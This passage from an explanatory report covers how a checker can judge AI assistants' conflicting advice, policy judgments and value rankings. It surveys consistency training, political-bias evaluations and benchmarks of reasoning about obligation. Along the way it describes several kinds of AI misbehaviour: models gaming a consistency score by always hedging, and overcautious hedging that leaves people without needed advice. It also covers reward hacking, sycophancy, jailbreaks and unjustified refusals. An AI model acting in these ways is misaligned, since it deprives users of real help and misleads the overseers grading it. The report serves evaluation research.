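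Records cannot settle whether fewer injuries are worth the detour. If there is a moral fact about this, the judge may be wrong and never find out. If the correct answer is what the judge would conclude on reflection, the debaters can test the judge's priorities, perhaps by asking whether the judge would accept the same delay to prevent injuries outside a school. If the correct answer depends on agreement, they could survey the residents. Li and colleagues note that in value-based argumentation, a theory from 2003, whether an argument is acceptable depends partly on how the audience ranks the values involved. Two judges who agree on every figure and forecast may therefore pick different winners even if both understood the debate.

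A debater could also argue that the facts do not settle the question. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this argument if the debater can justify it, since otherwise debaters would have to pretend to be certain. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds that when an answer depends on a disagreement between people, it is usually safe for an AI system to do nothing while people deliberate. In this debate, however, doing nothing leaves the street open to cars, as one side recommended.

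## How a checker can treat advice, policy judgments and values

Suppose an assistant wrote "You should repair the boiler" in one session and "You should replace the boiler" in another. Whether a checker should penalise the assistant depends on things the two sentences leave out. The checker can establish these in a fixed order, and can often stop early because one answer makes the later steps unnecessary.

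### Six steps

1. Identify what each output does. It may assert a fact, give advice, issue a command, grant permission or evaluate something. An essay that the user ordered for one side of an argument is not the assistant's own advice, so the checker can set it aside.
2. Fill in what the words leave open: who the output is for, its goal and standard, the information behind it, when the person should act and what the options are. Take these from the conversation, and leave blank whatever it does not supply.
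3. Locate the negation, and decide whether the output means "must", "should" or "could".
4. Ask whether the user can do both acts. If so, or if both outputs only grant permission, the pair is compatible unless one output denies what the other says. A compatible pair needs no label.
5. Ask whether each output is a final verdict or one consideration. "A new boiler would cut your bills" is a reason to replace the boiler, and an assistant can consistently go on to recommend repairing it.
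6. Assign a label.

The first five steps draw on published work. Step 1 follows a suggestion by Jo and colleagues to decide what kind of imperative a sentence is before rewriting it. The missing details in step 2 come mostly from Kratzer's account of "must", and step 3 from the work of Silk and Homer on "should". Step 4 adapts Vranas's test for inconsistent imperatives, and step 5 uses W. D. Ross's distinction between prima facie and final obligations. The order of the steps, the labels and the responses to them are inferences from that work and are untested as a procedure.

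| Label | When it applies | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Both outputs answer the same question, and one denies exactly what the other says | Penalise, because one of them is false |
| Practical conflict | Both are final recommendations on the same question, and the user cannot follow both | Ask a follow-up question, and penalise if nothing relevant changed |
| Different questions | The outputs differ in one of the details from step 2, or in a condition | Leave alone, unless the user asked one general question and got two narrow answers |
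| Difference in values | The question and the facts are the same, but the outputs rank the considerations differently | Leave alone if the users supplied the rankings, and otherwise ask |
| Undetermined | The checker cannot complete one of the steps | Ask if the stakes justify it, and otherwise leave alone |

When two recommendations are impossible to follow together and also come from a difference in values, the label "difference in values" takes priority because it explains the conflict.

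When an assistant changes its advice, it is better to change a detail in the question and compare the answers than to ask the assistant why, since a model can produce a plausible reason for either reply. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test for a model's written reasoning. Researchers change a factor that the reasoning treated as decisive, then see whether the answer changes accordingly. If the assistant recommended a new boiler because the old one was 20 years old, the checker can ask again about a boiler that is five years old.

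### Six pairs

| Outputs | What decides the label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Asked "Is it all right to read my daughter's diary?": "Yes, it's all right." Asked "Is it OK for me to read my daughter's diary?": "No, it isn't OK." | Only the wording of the question changed | Contradiction |
| "You should repair the boiler." / "You should replace the boiler." | Both are final verdicts, based on the same plumber's report | Practical conflict |
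| "Don't lend your brother money." / "If you lend him money, put the terms in writing." | The second applies only if the user lends the money | Different questions |
| "You may paint the fence now." / "You may leave it until spring." | Both grant permission | None, because they are compatible |
| "Your mother should move into a care home, because her safety comes first." / "Your mother should stay in her house, because her wishes come first." | The facts are the same but the rankings differ | Difference in values |
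| "I don't think you should confront him." / "You could confront him." | The first may advise against confronting him or only deny that he should be confronted | Undetermined |

The replies about the diary have the form PA and ¬PA, so they contradict each other. If the replies had been "You should read it" and "You shouldn't read it", they would have the form OA and O¬A, and the checker would label them a practical conflict. It could still penalise the assistant, because paraphrasing the question is no reason to change the advice. Repeating each version of the question several times would show whether the wording or chance caused the difference. If it was chance, training the model to ignore wording would not fix the inconsistency.

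The advice about the brother is ordinary fallback advice, which conditional obligation can represent without conflict. A program that stored only "put the terms in writing" would wrongly record the assistant as having recommended the loan.

For the mother's care, it matters who ranked the values. If two sisters asked separately and each said what mattered most to her, the assistant applied each sister's values correctly. If one sister asked twice without giving a ranking, the assistant supplied one on Monday and the opposite one on Thursday. Neither reply is necessarily false, but she would want to know that the recommendation depended on a ranking she hadn't chosen. A good follow-up is to state a ranking and see whether the assistant keeps to it.

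For the last pair, the checker could ask, "Would it be a mistake to confront him?" A "yes" would mean the assistant had advised against it, so the pair would really conflict if "You could" was meant as approval.

### Strong advice in weak words

The strength of an assistant's advice is hard to judge from its wording. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) reports that human advice-givers used words such as "must", "should" and "have to" 47.9 and 51.0 times per 10,000 words in two settings, while eleven models used them between 13.0 and 33.5 times. An assistant's "you could" may therefore sometimes mean what a friend would mean by "you should".

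Developers' rules can encourage mild wording even for urgent advice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, tells the assistant not to be "prescriptive about the solution" when someone is in danger. In one example, a user reports a strong smell of gas, and the approved reply says the user "might consider leaving the area immediately". Nobody would take this to mean that staying is just as good. In another approved reply, to a user with a stranger outside the house, the assistant lists steps that "you should take immediately". The two replies seem about equally urgent, so a checker that graded strength by the verb alone would get one of them wrong. It would do better to ask what a sensible user would think the assistant wanted them to do.

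### Splitting a policy judgment

The judgment "The city should lower the speed limit to 20 miles an hour" depends on forecasts of the lower limit's effects and on how much each effect matters. A checker can therefore split a policy judgment into forecasts, value weights and a recommendation, and compare each separately. This resembles Stevenson's distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude, though applying that distinction to a checker is this report's inference.

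Suppose two outputs agree that the lower limit would prevent 10 serious injuries a year and cost drivers 200,000 hours. Let w be the number of drivers' hours worth giving up to prevent one injury. The net benefit, measured in hours, is

10w − 200,000,

which is positive when w is above 20,000.

| Output | Weight w | Net benefit | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30,000 | +100,000 | Lower the limit |
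| Second | 10,000 | −100,000 | Keep the limit |

The recommendations are opposite, but each follows from the shared forecasts and the weight its output used. The checker labels the conflict a difference in values. If both outputs had used a weight of exactly 20,000, the options would have tied, and neither recommendation would have followed.

Now suppose both outputs use a weight of 30,000. The net benefit is +100,000 hours both times, so "Keep the limit" does not follow. Either the assistant made a mistake or it relied on something it left out, such as the cost of new signs. A follow-up question can show which, and if nothing was left out, the checker should penalise the second output.

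Assistants seldom state their weights, but their recommendations restrict what those weights could be. Suppose the assistant supports the lower speed limit in this city but opposes it in another, where it would also prevent 10 injuries but add only 100,000 hours to drivers' travel time. The first recommendation requires w to be at least 20,000 and the second requires it to be at most 10,000, so no single weight supports both. As in the test of bail decisions, the overseer can detect the reversal without knowing the right weight, if the two cities are alike in other relevant ways.

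When the forecasts differ, the checker can compare them like any other factual claims. "It would prevent ten injuries a year" and "It would prevent two", both based on the same police data, cannot both be right. An overseer can point out that contradiction without taking a view on the speed limit.

Some policy views do not fit the formula. Someone who thinks a city must never accept injuries for the sake of convenience will not give a number for w. In such cases, the checker should compare the principles stated in the outputs. If there are none, the pair is undetermined.

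### Two ways to get it wrong

A checker can err by punishing harmless conflicts or by ignoring unjustified reversals. The first error is a particular danger when developers use the checker's verdicts to train a model. In the framework of Pres and colleagues, a function φ scores related outputs together. In its simplest form, φ is 0 if the outputs are consistent and −1 if they are not. A model that answered every request for advice with "It depends on your priorities" would score 0 on every pair, the best possible score. Pres and colleagues warn of models that "trivially avoid contradiction" in this way, and suggest also training for helpfulness or limiting how far the model can drift from its original behaviour.

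A rough calculation shows why false alarms matter even if developers also reward helpfulness. Let r be the share of pairs that the checker flags when the model gives definite advice, λ the weight on consistency, and h the helpfulness that the model loses by always hedging. Hedging then earns a higher total reward whenever

λr > h.

Suppose λ is 1 and h is 0.2. If 5% of pairs are unjustified reversals and the checker flags only those, the penalty for definite advice is 0.05, and it is still worth giving. If the checker also flags harmless conflicts in another 25% of pairs, r rises to 0.30 and hedging becomes the better choice. These numbers are invented, but more false alarms always increase the incentive to hedge.

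Hedging can leave people without advice they need. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four small or inexpensive models with the top-voted replies on a Reddit forum for relationship advice. On 153 posts, at least 70% of the substantial comments favoured leaving, typically because of abuse, infidelity or a threat to someone's safety. The models recommended leaving about half as often as people did, although they identified many of the same warning signs. The forum probably favours break-ups more than most friends would, and van Nuenen does not treat it as a standard of good advice. But its members agreed most on these posts, and the gap between people and models widened as agreement increased.

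The models in that study might do well on a consistency check, because "You deserve respect" conflicts with almost nothing.

The second error lets an assistant give arbitrary advice. If a checker accepts every conflict as a difference in values, it will also accept bail decisions that favour the suspect with the worse record, and moral verdicts that change when the question is reworded.

How to balance the errors depends on what happens to flagged pairs. For training, it seems best to penalise only contradictions, reversals under a close paraphrase, and recommendations that no single set of weights could support. In an audit, where a person reads the flagged pairs, a checker can reasonably flag every practical conflict, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes to review.

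### What consistency training has achieved

Developers have trained models to be more consistent, mostly by teaching them to ignore parts of a prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods. The first records a model's answer to a plain prompt, then trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a leading question or a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around its safety training. The second matches the model's internal activations instead of its words. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the first was better at stopping jailbreaks.

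With advice, someone has to decide which parts of the prompt the model should ignore. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes the problem as models behaving differently when prompts differ only in "framing, style, or surrounding context", but the surrounding context often contains the person's goal and options, which should affect the advice. If a user adds "I'm sure my landlord is wrong", the model's account of the lease shouldn't change, but "I'd rather have free time than money" should perhaps change its advice about a job.

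Pres and colleagues allow for this by grouping users by their declared principles. Users in the same group should get answers that agree. If two groups' principles prescribe different behaviour, each group's answer should satisfy its own principles and not the other's. φ then penalises a model for giving both groups the same advice, so it sometimes requires a practical conflict between the answers. They add that users should state or agree to their group, and that nobody should infer it from protected attributes.

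Consistency training can also make bad behaviour more stable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods to 108 models they had trained to misbehave. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, but they increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of training runs reduced the models' tendency to confirm users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Africa and Mani's explanation is that pressure for consistency tends to suppress behaviour that varies with the prompt and reinforce behaviour that is already stable.

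This shows why a penalty for contradiction is not enough, though it does not refute the result for Gemini, which nobody had trained to be sycophantic beforehand. If an assistant clears a user of blame in one reply and blames the user in another, the penalty doesn't determine which verdict the model will learn to repeat. Africa and Mani prove a related result for methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If misbehaviour becomes more likely as the score rises, keeping the top answer makes misbehaviour more common, and the effect grows with the number of answers. Developers can therefore check which answers their scoring favours before training on them.

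### Tests that reward opposite answers

Developers also give models paired political prompts, but mostly to check for equal treatment. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes a request from opposing political perspectives, such as Democrats' and Republicans' views on healthcare. A model then grades whether the two responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

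| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

A model can get a high score by writing two equally good essays with opposite conclusions. A checker that skipped step 1 would report contradictions in many of the best pairs. Some prompts ask for an opinion, as in "would you support…", and opposite answers to those could be a real conflict. But the score measures how well the model engaged with both prompts, so it is weak evidence of whether the opinions agreed.

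A model could treat both sides equally by helping neither, so Anthropic counts refusals separately. Refusal rates ranged from near zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had requested.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from charged liberal to charged conservative. The model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should not change with the question's slant. The grader penalises faults such as one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals and political opinions that the model presents as its own, so a model that recommended the same immigration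 policy to everyone would lose marks despite being consistent. Personal opinions were among the most common faults. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules take a similar approach. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". One character trait it has used in training is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the titles of OpenAI's early 2025 rules, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". OpenAI revised its rules again in August 2026, but the main changes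 listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as teenagers and false premises.

These rules affect how a checker should treat contested policies. If an assistant tells one user that the country should admit more immigrants and another that it should admit fewer, the two recommendations may reflect different weights, and neither has to be false. But unless the users had requested its opinion, the assistant broke Anthropic's rule both times. A developer with such a rule should object to each recommendation separately, whether or not the two agree. The rules help much less with the boiler or the mother's care, where the user wants a recommendation.

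### Whether a language model can do the checking

Pres and colleagues argue that judging whether two responses are consistent is much easier than producing consistent ones, so developers can use models as judges. This is plausible for facts, but judging advice also requires handling the logical relations between obligation, permission and negation correctly. Several studies have tested whether models can do this.

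Ozeki and colleagues gave five models 640 short inferences about what is obligatory or permitted. GPT-4o did best overall. The table shows its accuracy with no examples, with one solved example of each kind of inference, and with step-by-step reasoning.

| Inference | No examples | Solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory, so permitted | 57% | 82% | 78% |
| Not permitted, so not obligatory | 100% | 100% | 78% |
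| Not permitted, so obligatory not to | 72% | 90% | 32% |
| All 640 problems | 84% | 97% | 85% |

The first two inferences are either both valid or both invalid. Some of the errors on the first come from the wording of the problems, which sometimes expressed permission as "You can choose to". When told that you must look after your health, GPT-4o would not infer that you "can choose to" do so, because it took those words to mean that the act was optional. That is a reasonable reading, and many users would share it.

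The third row is more worrying for a checker, because a judge that misses this inference may not notice that "You are not permitted to sublet" and "You are required not to sublet" mean the same thing. Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o much worse at this inference. Solved examples helped, though Ozeki and colleagues caution that the model may only have been matching sentence patterns.

Models can also give too much weight to single words. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took 445 everyday sentences that did not express obligations and added "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to". GPT-4o classed 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones as obligations. People responded less strongly to the added words. On a scale from 0 to 5, their average rating rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

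The main prompt in that study asked whether a sentence was "deontic", a term a linguist might apply to any sentence with "should". But the effect persisted when the prompt asked whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", which "You should have an umbrella when it rains" clearly does not. A checker with this bias would treat ordinary advice as a strict duty and report a contradiction between "You should take an umbrella" and "You don't have to take an umbrella", which are compatible. Park and colleagues reduced the bias by giving models solved examples with the reasoning behind each answer.

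Models also make errors with conditional rules. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classic puzzle in which the solver picks the cards that could reveal a broken rule. One rule is "If it is sunny, then the guard is obliged to unlock the door." The correct cards are "Sunny" and "Guard leaving", since the guard breaks the rule only by failing to unlock the door when it is sunny. The larger gpt-oss model and two Qwen3 models chose correctly, but six other open models did not. The paper includes this problem as an example of an error, so the result does not show how often such errors occur.

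Some outputs report what a long set of rules requires, and checking those is harder still. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems about US taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law, with a harder subset in each area. OpenAI's o3 had the top result on both the hard baggage and hard tax problems, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2. It calculated 90.8% of the baggage fees correctly but only 44.4% of the tax bills. On the hard housing questions, the best score was about 47 out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" cases. Many of the errors were wrong answers rather than failures to produce a usable answer. This suggests that a judge needs explicit instructions to answer "undetermined" when it cannot complete a step.

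All these models now lag behind the best available, so current error rates may be much lower. The results are more useful as a guide to what to test before relying on a judge. Developers could test it on pairs with known labels, including two permissions, a pair with fallback advice, and a "should" beside a "don't have to". They could also present each pair in both orders, since the label should not depend on which output comes first.

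It would also help to divide the work between a model and a short program. The model could fill in the details from step 2 and quote the words in the conversation that support each one. The program could then apply the labeling rules, which are simple once the details are in place. If the model cannot quote anything to show that both boiler replies relied on the same plumber's report, the program should return "undetermined", even if the model reports with certainty that the replies contradict each other.
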